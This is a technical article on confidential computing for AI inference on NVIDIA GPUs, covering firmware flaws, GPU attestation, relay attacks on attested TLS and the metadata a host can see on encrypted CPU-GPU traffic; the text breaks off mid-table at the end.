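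Ordinary programming errors are probably most likely in the GSP, because it handles so many commands. An attacker who ran code there would have the master secret, and with it every session key, the prompts and the weights. A hostile host can't send its own commands, because it lacks the key that authenticates them, but it can alter the plaintext headers around legitimate commands, which the GSP has to read before it can verify anything. A tenant has much better access, because the tenant's VM holds the keys and can send any command. But a tenant who rents the whole GPU and breaks the GSP finds only their own data there. To reach the next customer's data, the attacker's code would have to survive the reset, the wipe and the fresh signature checks.

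SEC2's bugs could take several forms:

- If its wiping failed, the next tenant might find the last one's weights or KV cache.
- If it drew the boundary of the protected region wrongly, part of a model could sit in memory that the host can read.
- If the patents are right and it guards the identity key, a leak would let an attacker impersonate a genuine GPU. This would outlast the session and even the repair of the bug, because the stolen key would work until NVIDIA revoked its certificate.

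The copy engines do a much narrower job, so they have fewer ways to fail. But they are the only engines that application software can use to move data out of the protected region, and if they failed to encrypt that data, they would write plaintext to shared memory. NVIDIA can't patch a circuit, though it might be able to have the driver avoid a faulty function.

### Published flaws

None of the 2025 and 2026 disclosures of GPU firmware flaws in NVIDIA's data-centre boards describes data being stolen from a GPU in confidential mode. However, the disclosures are short and leave out much of what a customer using that mode would want to know.

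Two vulnerabilities concern the VBIOS. NIST's *CVE-2024-0141 Detail* describes a flaw in Hopper boards with eight GPUs that lets a tenant write to an unsupported register and put the GPU in a bad state. The listed consequence is denial of service, which all the chip makers exclude from their threat models. Still, the flaw shows that a tenant could reach a setting the firmware should have blocked. The UAE Cyber Security Council circulated a warning about it in March 2025 that listed its severity as 6.8 out of 10.

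The second VBIOS flaw, from September 2025, is a more worrying type. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23301* (2025) describes a misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe debug access level, and confidential mode depends on debugging being closed. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-23301* lists Hopper and Blackwell boards as affected and gives a severity of 4.2, calculated assuming no loss of confidentiality and a small loss of integrity. Those assumptions may well be correct, but the notice doesn't mention confidential mode, so a customer can't tell whether the GPU would have blocked the debug setting or shown it in its attestation report. NIST's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* describes the same problem in the LS10, the chip that switches traffic between GPUs.

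The higher scores are for vulnerabilities in the HGX Management Controller, which manages the GPU board. On Hopper, a vulnerability with a severity score of 8.1 could let an attacker with administrator rights on the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) gain the same rights on this controller, possibly leading to code execution and data disclosure. In September 2025, GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, published an entry with almost the same description for the GB200, GB300 and B300, all from the Blackwell generation. Confidential mode should withstand this attack, because its threat model already assumes that the attacker controls the BMC. But that argument depends entirely on the GPU's firewall and signature checks.

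Other chips on the board also run firmware. Vulners' *CVE-2025-33242* describes a flaw in a controller in the B300's network hardware that could allow denial of service and data tampering. Network hardware is outside the GPU's TCB and should only handle ciphertext.

Outside researchers have found more serious firmware flaws in the DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop AI computer. BeyondMachines' *NVIDIA releases security update for DGX Spark AI computing platform* lists fourteen flaws in one update, several of them in a firmware component called SROOT. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) describes another, published in August 2026, that could let a privileged attacker write outside a memory buffer and possibly run code. It has a severity score of 8.2, and NVIDIA credits Alex Matrosov with reporting it and three others. The Spark is a different machine, so these findings aren't evidence of flaws in an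 H100. However, they suggest that the short list of known firmware flaws in data-centre GPUs may partly reflect how few people have looked, since studying an H100 in confidential mode requires a server rather than a desktop machine.

Driver flaws can do as much damage as firmware flaws, because the driver holds the same session keys at the other end of the link. In May 2026, OSG (2026) relayed an NVIDIA bulletin about several Linux driver vulnerabilities that could allow privilege escalation and information disclosure. One flaw, described in Vulners' *CVE-2026-24197*, affects the feature that splits a GPU among several users. Insecure default settings could corrupt data or hang the GPU while an administrator changes the partitions. Confidential VMs currently get whole GPUs, so this flaw does not affect them.

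### How much outsiders have examined

The IBM and Ohio State study is the closest thing to an outside audit of the H100's confidential mode. The researchers tested the mode's boundary but not the code behind it, and reported all their findings to NVIDIA before publication. Google's reviewers had the source code for Intel's TDX module, and the reviewers of Meta's service had Meta's source code, but NVIDIA's GPU firmware appears to have had no comparable public review. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list encrypted firmware among Hopper's security features, so independent researchers may be unable to study even the binary.

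Osborne (2026) argues in *AI's hidden attack surface* that AI security still tends to stop at the software layer, despite exploits of GPU memory, ways around server firmware checks, and counterfeit chips. Eclypsium's work with NVIDIA does address the infrastructure below that layer, but it demonstrates what a compromise there could do to a model rather than searching the GPU's firmware for a bug that would allow one.

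Basic documentation has also been slow to arrive. In June 2026, three years after early access to the H100's confidential mode began, the developer Zhi Wang submitted a description of the FSP's boot messages to the Linux kernel project. Courbot (2026), another contributor to the driver, called it "super useful". The description covers how a driver communicates with the FSP, but the FSP's own code remains closed.

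### What changed with Blackwell

Blackwell kept the FSP boot route but changed the protocol. Hopper uses version 1 of the boot handshake and Blackwell uses version 2 (Hubbard, 2026). Their signatures also differ in size, as Hubbard (2025) confirmed in reply to a reviewer. Gu and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's own driver that Blackwell adds a second route, in which SEC2 starts the GSP much as the FSP does. They suspect that NVIDIA is consolidating the early security checks in SEC2. Hubbard's patches describe only the FSP route, which is consistent with this reading if the second route is optional and the Linux driver doesn't use it.

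Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on H100s, and nobody has published an equivalent register scan for Blackwell, which could have more or fewer open fields. Customers who move to the newer chips for encrypted NVLink are therefore relying on a boot protocol and a firewall that outsiders have tested even less. Flaws can also affect both generations, as the debug misconfiguration of 2025 did.

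## What attestation proves

Customers can't read the GPU's firmware, so they rely on a signed report about it. The report lets them check that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU and that NVIDIA released the firmware the chip measured. A valid report doesn't show that the firmware is free of flaws, or that the GPU it describes is the one that will process the customer's prompt. Several products have failed to ensure that the two GPUs are the same.

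### From the fused key to the report

When NVIDIA manufactures an H100, it burns a unique device identity key into the silicon. Nobody can change the key afterwards. NVIDIA also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to one of its GPUs.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, called the attestation key. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU derives this key from a fused secret and the measurements of specific firmware. Different firmware should therefore produce a different attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key. If someone copied the attestation key from a GPU with flawed firmware, the GPU would stop using that key once its owner installed the fix, but the stolen key's certificate could still look valid until NVIDIA revoked it.

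A verifier checks all this in order:

1. It collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for the attestation key and the device identity. NVIDIA's driver supplies the other three, for the provisioner that signed the device's certificate, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root.
2. It replaces the supplied root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could supply a false root with a whole false chain beneath it.
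3. It checks the signatures up to the root and asks NVIDIA's revocation service about the status of each certificate.
4. It requests the attestation report from the GPU and checks the signature with the public half of the attestation key.
5. It reads from the report which driver and which VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware) are in use, downloads NVIDIA's reference file for each, and checks those files' own signatures and certificates.
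6. It compares the hashes in the report with the values the two files allow.

There are two reference files because NVIDIA releases drivers and VBIOS versions separately. If every hash matches, the VM can set the GPU to a "ready" state. CUDA programs can't run on the GPU until it is in that state.

The revocation check in step 3 needs a network connection, which the host controls. The host can't forge NVIDIA's signed response, but it can block it. If the verifier continued without a response, the host could hide a revocation. A careful customer therefore treats a missing response as a failed check, even though this causes an outage whenever NVIDIA's service is down.

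### What the 64 records cover

The GPU has protected storage for up to 64 measurements. Each record in the report contains a hash, its size and the type of measurement. The storage can combine a new measurement with the old one instead of overwriting it, so later code can't erase the trace of earlier code.

The GPU measures selected registers that matter most for security, along with evidence that it finished setting up confidential mode. Ideally it would measure every register and all of its memory, but NVIDIA judged this impractical because there is too much state and NVIDIA would have to work out a known-good value for all of it. Changes to anything outside the selection do not alter the report. An attack on running firmware might not alter it either, since code injected through a memory error after start-up need not change a hash taken during start-up.

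Some records have no reference value. The GPU logs security events, errors and policy settings that affect its security, and these can differ between two healthy GPUs. The customer's software has to interpret them. A customer who only looks for mismatches with NVIDIA's files will miss whatever these records contain.

### Where the verifier runs

NVIDIA offers a local verifier and a remote one. The local verifier is an open-source program that runs inside the confidential VM, typically while the VM starts. By default, it allows applications to use the GPU only if every check succeeds. The remote verifier, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, runs on a server outside the VM.

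The local verifier is good enough for deciding inside the VM whether to send data to the GPU. It gives a remote user less assurance, because the user sees only a message from the VM that the checks passed. A backdoored VM image could include a verifier that approves everything. The user therefore also has to check the processor's report on the VM image and know that the approved image contains a verifier that performs the checks correctly.

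With the remote service, the user or the model owner can authenticate the verifier directly. The service is also easier to maintain, because NVIDIA can add support for a new GPU in one place, whereas everyone who uses the local verifier has to rebuild their image.

A verifier run locally still depends on NVIDIA because it fetches revocation answers and reference files from NVIDIA's servers. An independent verifier would need the same data. A third party can therefore check whether an H100's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, but has no independent knowledge of what those values should be.

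### Approved firmware can still be flawed

A matching hash shows that the GPU runs a version NVIDIA released, but the hash still matches if that version has a bug. In September 2025, for example, NVIDIA disclosed a VBIOS misconfiguration that could let an attacker set an unsafe debug level. A board with the affected VBIOS would presumably have passed the comparison the day before the disclosure, because it was running what NVIDIA had shipped.

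The checks protect customers well against an operator who flashes altered firmware, but they all depend on NVIDIA, which controls the chip, the firmware, the reference values and the revocation service. Someone inside the company, or a thief with enough of its signing keys, could make firmware that leaks session keys and add its hash to a reference file, and every step above would still succeed.

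### Old versions with valid signatures

The GPU accepts old firmware with a known flaw as long as NVIDIA signed it, so the verifier has to catch a rollback. The ordinary comparison may miss it because, in step 5, the verifier chooses its reference files by the versions named in the report. If a GPU has a two-year-old VBIOS, it correctly reports that version, the verifier fetches the reference file for it, and the hashes match. NVIDIA could prevent this by revoking the old reference file's certificate, which verifiers also check. Otherwise the customer needs their own rule to reject any version below a certain number, even if its hash matches.

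Processors have the same problem, which AMD partly addresses through the key that signs attestation reports. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, note that AMD's firmware derives this key from secrets in the chip and the version of the trusted firmware, so old and patched versions sign reports with different keys. This is harder to fake than a version number that the firmware fills in, which was the weakness Trail of Bits found in Meta's client. The customer still has to reject reports from the old version.

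Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing on data from several parties, puts such a rule in a policy file. According to *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, the file sets minimum firmware and build versions for AMD processors, the expected measurement of the VM at launch, and the VM's permitted settings. It can also specify an individual chip. The client applies the policy itself, so each customer decides which versions are recent enough.

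A verifier can enforce a minimum firmware version because version numbers have an order. Old guest images are harder to reject because the verifier receives only a hash, which doesn't show whether the image is from last week or last year. The customer has to keep a list of approved hashes and either delete old entries or make them expire, as Meta now does.

Raising a minimum also takes coordination. If the customer does so before the operator has updated the machines, working servers fail their checks and the service goes down, but until the customer raises it, vulnerable servers keep passing. The stricter policy affects only future checks. A VM that has already received the key to the weights still has it in memory, so the customer also has to restart or re-attest running VMs.

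### Two reports, one machine

A confidential GPU server produces one report signed under Intel's or AMD's root and another signed under NVIDIA's. The two reports usually go to different services. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of CC* evaluated Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX and H100s. It used Intel's Trust Authority and NVIDIA's remote service, alongside open-source tools, to test whether attestation could cover both the CPU and the GPU consistently.

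The VM's and GPU's attestation reports can both be genuine without describing the same machine. For example, the host could attach a GPU in devtools mode, which has no protection, to a customer's VM and forward a report from a second GPU that is in confidential mode. A fresh random challenge doesn't expose this, because the host can pass the same challenge to the second GPU.

The VM can detect a substitute GPU that forwards another GPU's attestation report. The driver authenticates the GPU and agrees on keys with it in the same exchange, then fetches the report over the resulting encrypted session. The substitute can open a session only under its own identity, which doesn't match the signature on the forwarded report.

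A remote user has no part in that session, so their evidence that the two chips are linked is indirect. The processor's report covers the VM image, which contains the driver and verifier that block the use of an unverified GPU. The VM can also put a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's report, in a field reserved for the VM's own data, which helps someone who later compares the two reports. But as Sardar and colleagues point out, AMD's firmware signs whatever the VM puts in that field without interpreting it. Either way, the user has to rely on their check of the software in the VM to conclude that the two chips belong together.

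### Whose connection is it?

The user's connection must also lead to that machine. Most of the recent problems with this have been in schemes called attested TLS, which combine attestation with the protocol that secures web traffic.

In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client sends a random number and a value *gˣ*, and the server replies with *gʸ*. Both sides can then compute the secret *gˣʸ*, but an eavesdropper can't. The server sends its certificate and signs the exchange with the certificate's private key. Once the server's part of the handshake is complete, both sides can derive the keys that will encrypt the application data. "Intra-handshake" attestation puts the attestation report inside the handshake, usually in the certificate.

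In Cocos AI's version, up to release 0.8.2, the client sent a 64-byte random number, and the VM generated a new key pair for the connection. The VM computed the hash SHA3-512(public key ‖ random number) and requested a report from the processor that included it. The client then recomputed the hash from the certificate it received. A match showed that a genuine TEE had produced this public key in response to this request.

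Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, examined this and six other ways to tie a report to a connection. Muhammad Usama Sardar, of TU Dresden, leads the work. They tried four values on their own:

- the random number the client sends in any TLS handshake;
- a separate random number sent for attestation;
- an "early exporter", a value derived from the client's opening message;
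- the server's public key.

The other three methods combined these values. The researchers modelled all seven methods in ProVerif, a tool that automatically searches a protocol for attacks, and found that none stopped a relay. The client could accept a report from one machine while its connection ended at another.

The attack is easiest when the report contains only a random number. Suppose the user with the medical letter connects to an attacker's server. The attacker forwards the laptop's random number to a genuine confidential VM and returns the VM's genuine report, which contains that number. The report passes the laptop's checks, so the laptop sends the letter to the attacker, who didn't need to break the TEE or steal a key.

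Including the server's public key makes this relay much harder, because the attacker must sign the handshake with the matching private key, which should exist only inside the VM. If that key leaks, the attacker can present the genuine certificate and report, sign with the stolen key, and complete the handshake with their own *gʸ*.

So the claim that all seven methods fail covers two different situations. ProVerif shows what an attacker can do with a leaked key but not how likely the leak is. Miladinovic and colleagues, who work on Cocos AI, concede the gap and argue that their protocol is secure as long as the private key never leaves the TEE. Cocos AI made a new key for every connection, so an attacker would also have had to extract it while the client was waiting, which is difficult. But a stolen certificate key also lets an attacker impersonate an ordinary web server, and attestation was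 meant to provide stronger protection than an ordinary web server has.

Sources also disagree about how a key might leak. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official record of the Cocos AI flaw, lists physical access, side channels and transient execution attacks, which exploit instructions that a processor runs before determining whether they are needed. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for certifying which organisation a TEE machine belongs to, argues that under its own assumptions only a physical attack would leak the key. Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker might guess a key without extracting it, because some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success, and a key made from those numbers could be predictable. The attestation report would still be valid, because it contains the key's hash but no evidence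 of how the VM generated the key.

### The affected products and their makers' replies

The table follows the account that Sardar and colleagues gave in September 2026. All of these products had put attestation inside the handshake.

| Product | What the report contained | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | Client's TLS random number; in an updated specification, attestation random number and server's public key | No acknowledgement in the researchers' timeline; still vulnerable, in their analysis |
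| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | Attestation random number and server's public key | Published an advisory in July 2026; still vulnerable, in their analysis |
| Cocos AI | The same, up to version 0.8.2 | Published advisories in March and August 2026 |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's attested TLS project | The same | Archived in July 2026 |
| Privasys | Evidence not tied to the TLS session | Archived the in-handshake version of two libraries and moved to attestation after the handshake, September 2026 |

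Meta's original design is the most troubling entry because it allowed a relay without a stolen key, in a service meant for WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits had audited the service without finding the relay, which Miladinovic and colleagues attribute to the audit's lack of formal methods. Meta's updated specification includes the server's public key, so a relay should now require a key leak.

Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* says version 0.9.0 fixes the architectural flaw by moving the evidence out of the certificate. Cocos AI's August advisories describe further mistakes in the in-handshake code. In one, the client could accept an AMD report whose data field was empty or missing, so nothing tied the report to the connection.

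Another reply, *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), came from Anjuna, a competitor that sells confidential computing software. Van Lare correctly argues that the flaw is in one protocol, not in the hardware or attestation itself. He recommends attesting the TEE first, giving it a secret only if it passes, and building the connection from that secret. But in the usual key-release procedure, the sender encrypts the secret to a one-time public key from the attestation report. If an attacker can extract private keys from the TEE, that procedure fails too.

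### Tying the report to the session

Sardar and colleagues distinguish three strengths of binding: a report can be tied to the shared secret *gˣʸ*, to the key that protects the client's handshake messages, or to the key that protects the client's data. Each binding implies the ones before it. A user who wants to protect a prompt needs the third, and they conclude that attestation inside the handshake can't provide it alone. The data key depends on the handshake up to the server's final message, and the server has to send its report before that message.

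Their preferred remedy is to attest after the handshake. Usama and Tiru (2026) presented a version that leaves the TLS handshake unchanged. Once the encrypted connection exists, the client requests evidence over it, and the server answers with a certificate, a signature and a closing check value tied to that connection, so evidence made for one connection fails on another.

The connection opens before the client has verified what is at the other end, so an application could send a prompt too early. *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, a post on Google Cloud's security community site, gives the simple solution of sending nothing sensitive until verification finishes. The post warns that this approach still depends on nobody being able to extract the private key. It proposes keeping the key in a separate module within the confidential VM, so that the server software can use it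 without holding it.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) takes another route, and one that isn't among the seven. Its prototype, TLSLatch, puts a hash of the server's *gʸ* in the report:

*b* = H(server-role tag, group, *gʸ*)

The client computes the same hash from its own record of the handshake. An attacker who substitutes their own *gʸ* causes a mismatch, and one who forwards the genuine *gʸ* can't compute the shared secret without *y*, so stealing the certificate's key is no longer enough to intercept the connection. The design assumes that the VM's kernel and TLS library handle *y* properly, and a component inside the VM must confirm that the value came from a live local connection.

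*TEE Anchor* addresses a related attack called diversion, in which the attacker steers the user to a genuine TEE housed where the attacker may be able to tamper with the hardware. The machine runs the right software and passes attestation. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show who owns the building it is in, so *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation certify that the machine belongs to it.

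There is no agreed standard yet for tying attestation to a TLS connection, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has a working group on the problem. The group's charter, *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, calls for a protocol that works with TLS 1.3 without changing existing TLS messages or how TLS derives its keys. That seems to rule out the repair Sardar's group proposed for in-handshake attestation, because that repair modifies the message containing the server's signature.

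By late September 2026 the IETF group had adopted only a document on goals and use cases. The post-handshake proposal and its in-handshake rival, described in *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer et al., 2026), were still individual drafts. Sardar co-wrote the first and has criticized the second, so he has a stake in the outcome. According to the minutes in the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*, a participant in March 2026 asked how anyone could be certain that Sardar's formal model was correct. The researchers have since published the model for others to run, and the security conference ESORICS accepted the paper. The relay is also simple enough to follow by hand, which is perhaps better evidence than the model's publication or the paper's acceptance.

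### The signatures underneath

Every step in this chain depends on public-key signatures. NVIDIA signs the firmware, certificates, reference files and revocation responses, and the GPU signs its own report. Equivalent signatures cover the Intel or AMD processor. An attacker who could forge the root's signature could certify their own key as belonging to a GPU that doesn't exist, then use that key to sign a report containing any measurements they liked.

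A large enough quantum computer could forge elliptic-curve signatures. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST published standards for signatures meant to resist such attacks.

If an attacker broke the signature algorithm used in GPU attestation, NVIDIA could sign new reference files with a different algorithm, and customers could update their verifiers. But the H100's device identity is an elliptic-curve key pair burned into the chip, and software can't replace it.

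## What the host can see and change between CPU and GPU

After attestation, the confidential VM and the GPU exchange weights, prompts and commands through memory that the host can read and write. They protect this traffic with session keys. The protection is strong for bulk data but uneven for the signals that coordinate the work.

### From one secret to 44 keys

The NVIDIA driver in the VM and the GPU System Processor (GSP) agree on a master secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the method that TLS also uses, and derive the session keys from it. Gu and colleagues listed all 44 on an H100:

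| GPU component | Traffic | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Small memory transfers, one key per direction | 2 |
| GSP | Reports of two kinds of memory fault | 2 |
| SEC2, the security processor | Work from applications and from the kernel drivers, with an encryption key and a signing key for each | 4 |
| SEC2 | Orders to wipe memory, with an encryption key and a signing key | 2 |
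| Eight copy engines | Data in each direction, for applications and for the kernel drivers | 32 |

Separate keys limit the damage from a leak. An application's key for one copy engine can't decrypt the commands sent to the GSP, though the master secret can be used to decrypt everything.

NVIDIA uses the cipher AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. For each message, the cipher produces a ciphertext and an authentication tag, a short check value that only someone with the key can compute. It also needs an initialization vector (IV), a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key. If an IV were repeated, identical messages would produce identical ciphertexts, and an attacker could tell that the messages were the same.

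The IV also stops replays. As Nertney and Mandakolathur explain, both ends count the messages, and the receiver decrypts with its own count, ignoring any number sent with the message. If the host saves message 7 and presents it again as message 8, the receiver computes the tag using a count of 8, finds a mismatch and rejects the message.

Several channels can share a copy engine and its keys, but each channel has its own pair of counters. The driver presumably gives the channels different counter ranges, because using the same key and IV on two channels would undermine the encryption.

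A key that has used up its IVs needs replacing. NVIDIA's software can do this automatically in some modes, but as of August 2025 it could not do so in Protected PCIe (the eight-GPU mode on Hopper) or in the single-GPU mode on Blackwell (NVIDIA, 2025). When the IVs run out in Protected PCIe, transfers fail, the application crashes, and the customer has to restart the VM to get new keys. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker with full access to the host can record ciphertext and try to break the key, so customers should decide how long to use each key.

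### One block of weights

Suppose the VM from the earlier example is loading Llama-3-8B. It has obtained the decryption key and holds about 16 gigabytes of plaintext weights in private memory. The driver moves them to the GPU in blocks. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced transfers from a Blackwell B200 back to the VM and found blocks of about 517 kilobytes, which matches the size of the bounce buffer. At that size, the whole model would take about 31,000 blocks. Each one travels as follows:

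1. The driver encrypts the block in private memory, using the key for application data on its way to a particular copy engine and the next IV.
2. It copies the ciphertext and the tag into the bounce buffer.
3. The copy engine fetches both over PCIe and computes the tag from its own key and counter.
4. If the tags match, the engine writes the decrypted block into the compute protected region, and both ends advance their counters.

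If the host flips one bit, the tags differ and the transfer fails. The transfer also fails if the host drops a block and passes on the next one, because the two counters no longer match. The host can still see when each block moved and how large it was.

The CUDA driver that performs steps 1 and 2 is closed source, so Gu and colleagues had to infer this sequence for weights. Asad and Grunseid's trace supports what they inferred. It recorded 17,505 calls to the decryption function of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while 8.25 GiB of data moved from the GPU to the VM. The calls processed 8.44 GiB in total.

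Encryption slows loading because only about one processor core per GPU does the encrypting. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. At those speeds, the 16 gigabytes would take between 1.6 and 4.6 seconds to cross the link, up from 0.3. The weights then stay on the GPU, so the delay occurs only at start-up.

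### Six paths with different protections

Gu and colleagues used their modified drivers to examine six kinds of traffic between the VM and one H100. They also examined the shared memory from the host's side. They used driver versions 550 and 570, so later versions may behave differently.

| Path | What it carries | Protected | Exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | GPU management | Contents of commands and replies | Headers, queue positions and memory addresses |
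| Memory transfers through the GSP | Small pieces of driver data | Contents | Duration, which depends on size |
| Memory faults | Reports of illegal memory accesses | Contents | A pointer that moves with each fault |
| Unified memory | Data pages moving between CPU and GPU | Copy-engine commands and their completion signals | SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase freed memory | Orders against alteration | Text of the orders; completion signals |
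| CUDA | Weights, prompts and GPU programs | Not established | Not established |

The clearest confirmed leak is in the commands to the GSP. After decoding the 1,588 command types, the researchers dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor. The driver had encrypted the body of each command but left the header in plaintext.

A host can find these headers without help from the VM. A table of 129 addresses shows where the command and reply queues are, and its first entry is the table's own address. The host can therefore find the table by checking each 4,096-byte page for a first value that equals the page's address. In the 64-gigabyte VMs that the researchers used, this takes about 17 million checks, which is little work for a computer. The host can then use the table to find every slot in both queues. Some commands fill more than one slot, and an observer can infer the type of command with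 high accuracy from the slot count in the header.

The host can therefore log when the VM manages its GPU, and sometimes what kind of operation it requests. The host can't read the operation's details, and prompts don't normally travel as management commands. But the finding contradicts Nertney and Mandakolathur's statement that any request entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted.

The host can also change the pointers that show which command is next. Gu and colleagues write that the host could make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands this way, but they do not report carrying out such an attack. If this channel uses message counters as the copy engines do, the GSP should reject a repeated or misplaced command, and the attack would only cause a denial of service. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the headers and pointers too.

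### Timing, queues and false completion signals

The GSP also moves small amounts of data for the driver. The researchers logged all 4,394 of these transfers (453 reads and 3,941 writes) over the life of one VM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time because most of that time was fixed overhead, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. A host that watches the requests and replies might be able to distinguish large transfers from small ones. The researchers measured the timing difference but did not use it to recover any secret. They suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

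A test program deliberately triggered memory faults. The GSP encrypted each fault report, and the only leak was the pointer that the register scan had also found.

Unified memory gives programs one address space across the CPU and the GPU, and a driver moves pages between them as needed. Normally, the driver writes a list of commands in system memory, adds the list to a queue and advances a pointer so that a copy engine fetches it. The GPU later updates a completion signal. In confidential mode, the copy engines' queues must be in protected GPU memory, but the driver on the CPU can't write there directly.

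NVIDIA's design starts with SEC2's queue in shared memory. The driver signs the commands in this queue, and SEC2 checks the signatures before it sets up 16 protected pairs of channels. One channel in each pair decrypts and launches later work, and the other tracks its progress. The driver then sends encrypted command lists, and the GPU returns encrypted completion signals.

SEC2's own queue pointers and completion signals remain unprotected. The host could change a pointer so that SEC2 reads a command list the host wrote, but SEC2 should reject the list because the host can't sign it. Gu and colleagues count the exposed fields as a confidentiality failure and the redirection as a partial threat to integrity.

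Similarly, when the driver frees GPU memory, it sends SEC2 a signed order to overwrite that memory. The host can read the order but can't alter it undetected. The completion signal is unprotected, so the host could falsely tell the driver that SEC2 had finished. The driver might then reuse memory that still held old data. This would probably not expose the data to another customer, because one VM has the whole GPU and the firmware wipes the memory again at reset. But it could matter if two programs in the same VM need protection from each other.

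Newer drivers have separate keys for wiping, whereas older ones reused a general signing key. One of the new keys is an encryption key that the driver doesn't use yet. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA plans to encrypt the wipe orders with it.

### The path that carries the weights

The researchers learned least about CUDA, the path that carries the customer's secrets. It has to protect user data such as prompts and weights, GPU programs, their arguments and launch settings, and the command queues. They intercepted calls to OpenSSL and saw the CUDA driver fetch keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but after set-up, most of the work happened inside closed software.

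Gu and colleagues therefore describe only how the design should work. Large transfers should go through the copy engines as ciphertext, and the GPU should fetch and decrypt the smaller arguments and settings itself. Asad and Grunseid's later count of encrypted blocks is good evidence about large transfers but doesn't cover the arguments, settings or queues. Other paths have plaintext headers, so this one may have them too.

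Gu and colleagues' paper records no reply from NVIDIA's product security team, and NVIDIA does not appear to have answered the findings in public.

### Several GPUs serving one model

A model that is too large for one GPU can run across several, which exchange intermediate results as they process each prompt. Those results are computed from the prompt and the weights, so they need protection too.

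Hopper's Protected PCIe mode leaves this NVLink traffic unencrypted. The four switches that connect the eight GPUs therefore handle plaintext and are part of the TCB, and NVIDIA has extended attestation to cover their configuration.

*Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, gives the reasoning behind this mode. The respondent agreed that a physical attacker could read the links but described three practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so analysers that can decode it may be hard to obtain. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach one. The probe might also disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice errors or lower performance. The respondent called the mode an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand.

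These obstacles would deter a casual intruder more than an operator, who owns the boards and can practise on spare ones. Customers are also unlikely to treat a slow server as evidence of a probe.

Blackwell's NVLink has built-in encryption hardware, but NVIDIA's August 2025 release allowed only one confidential Blackwell GPU per VM. A customer later reported on the same forum, in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, that eight B200s were working with full NVLink encryption under driver 590. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Kubernetes software now list confidential VMs with several B200s as supported.

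An earlier answer in that thread said that encryption on Blackwell would not degrade performance. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 11% to 18% in raw bandwidth between B200s. A small write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds, up from 3.7. They reported a 10% loss for all-reduce, the operation in which GPUs add up partial results, but the loss calculated from their own figures of 156 and 185 gigabytes per second is about 16%. These losses apply only while GPUs are communicating, so a whole service slows down much less.

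VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. When a model is spread over several B200 servers, a network card can ordinarily read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the CPUs and bounce buffers at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead, which would affect services that process prompts on one server and generate answers on another, because they have to move the KV cache between the two.

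### Direct access without a bounce buffer

The longer-term replacement for the bounce buffer is trusted device access, in which the VM lets an approved GPU read and write its private memory. The main standard is the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP). According to Gu and colleagues, the process works roughly like this:

1. The host assigns the GPU to the VM and starts the attestation.
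2. A trusted module on the processor checks the GPU's identity and firmware against its policy.
3. The module passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. The IOMMU, the unit that controls which memory each device can reach, opens the VM's private memory to that GPU.

Hardware at both ends encrypts everything that crosses PCIe, so the driver no longer has to decide what to encrypt. On the H100, that choice left the headers and completion signals exposed. Any switch between the processor and the GPU also has to support the encrypted traffic.

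Trusted access enlarges the TCB for the VM's own memory, because a compromised GPU could try to read secrets there that the VM never sent it. With bounce buffers, the processor blocks the GPU from private pages, so the GPU can read only what the VM sends. Intel's version of trusted access explicitly adds the device to the VM's TCB. An inference service already trusts the GPU with prompts and weights, so it loses little from this change unless the VM also holds other keys or records.

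Adoption has been slow because the processor, the GPU and the guest software must all support trusted access. AMD describes trusted access as a feature of its current processors and says attestation reports show whether it is present. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that it was not yet shipping on their Intel and B200 system. In October, *CVM-Store* (2026), a paper on storage for confidential VMs, still described TDISP as "not yet widely commercially available".

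### What slows inference down

Confidential mode hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, compared runs with protection on and off on one server with eight B200s. With well-tuned software, most losses were small:

| Workload | Throughput lost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% in most tests | Little remains |
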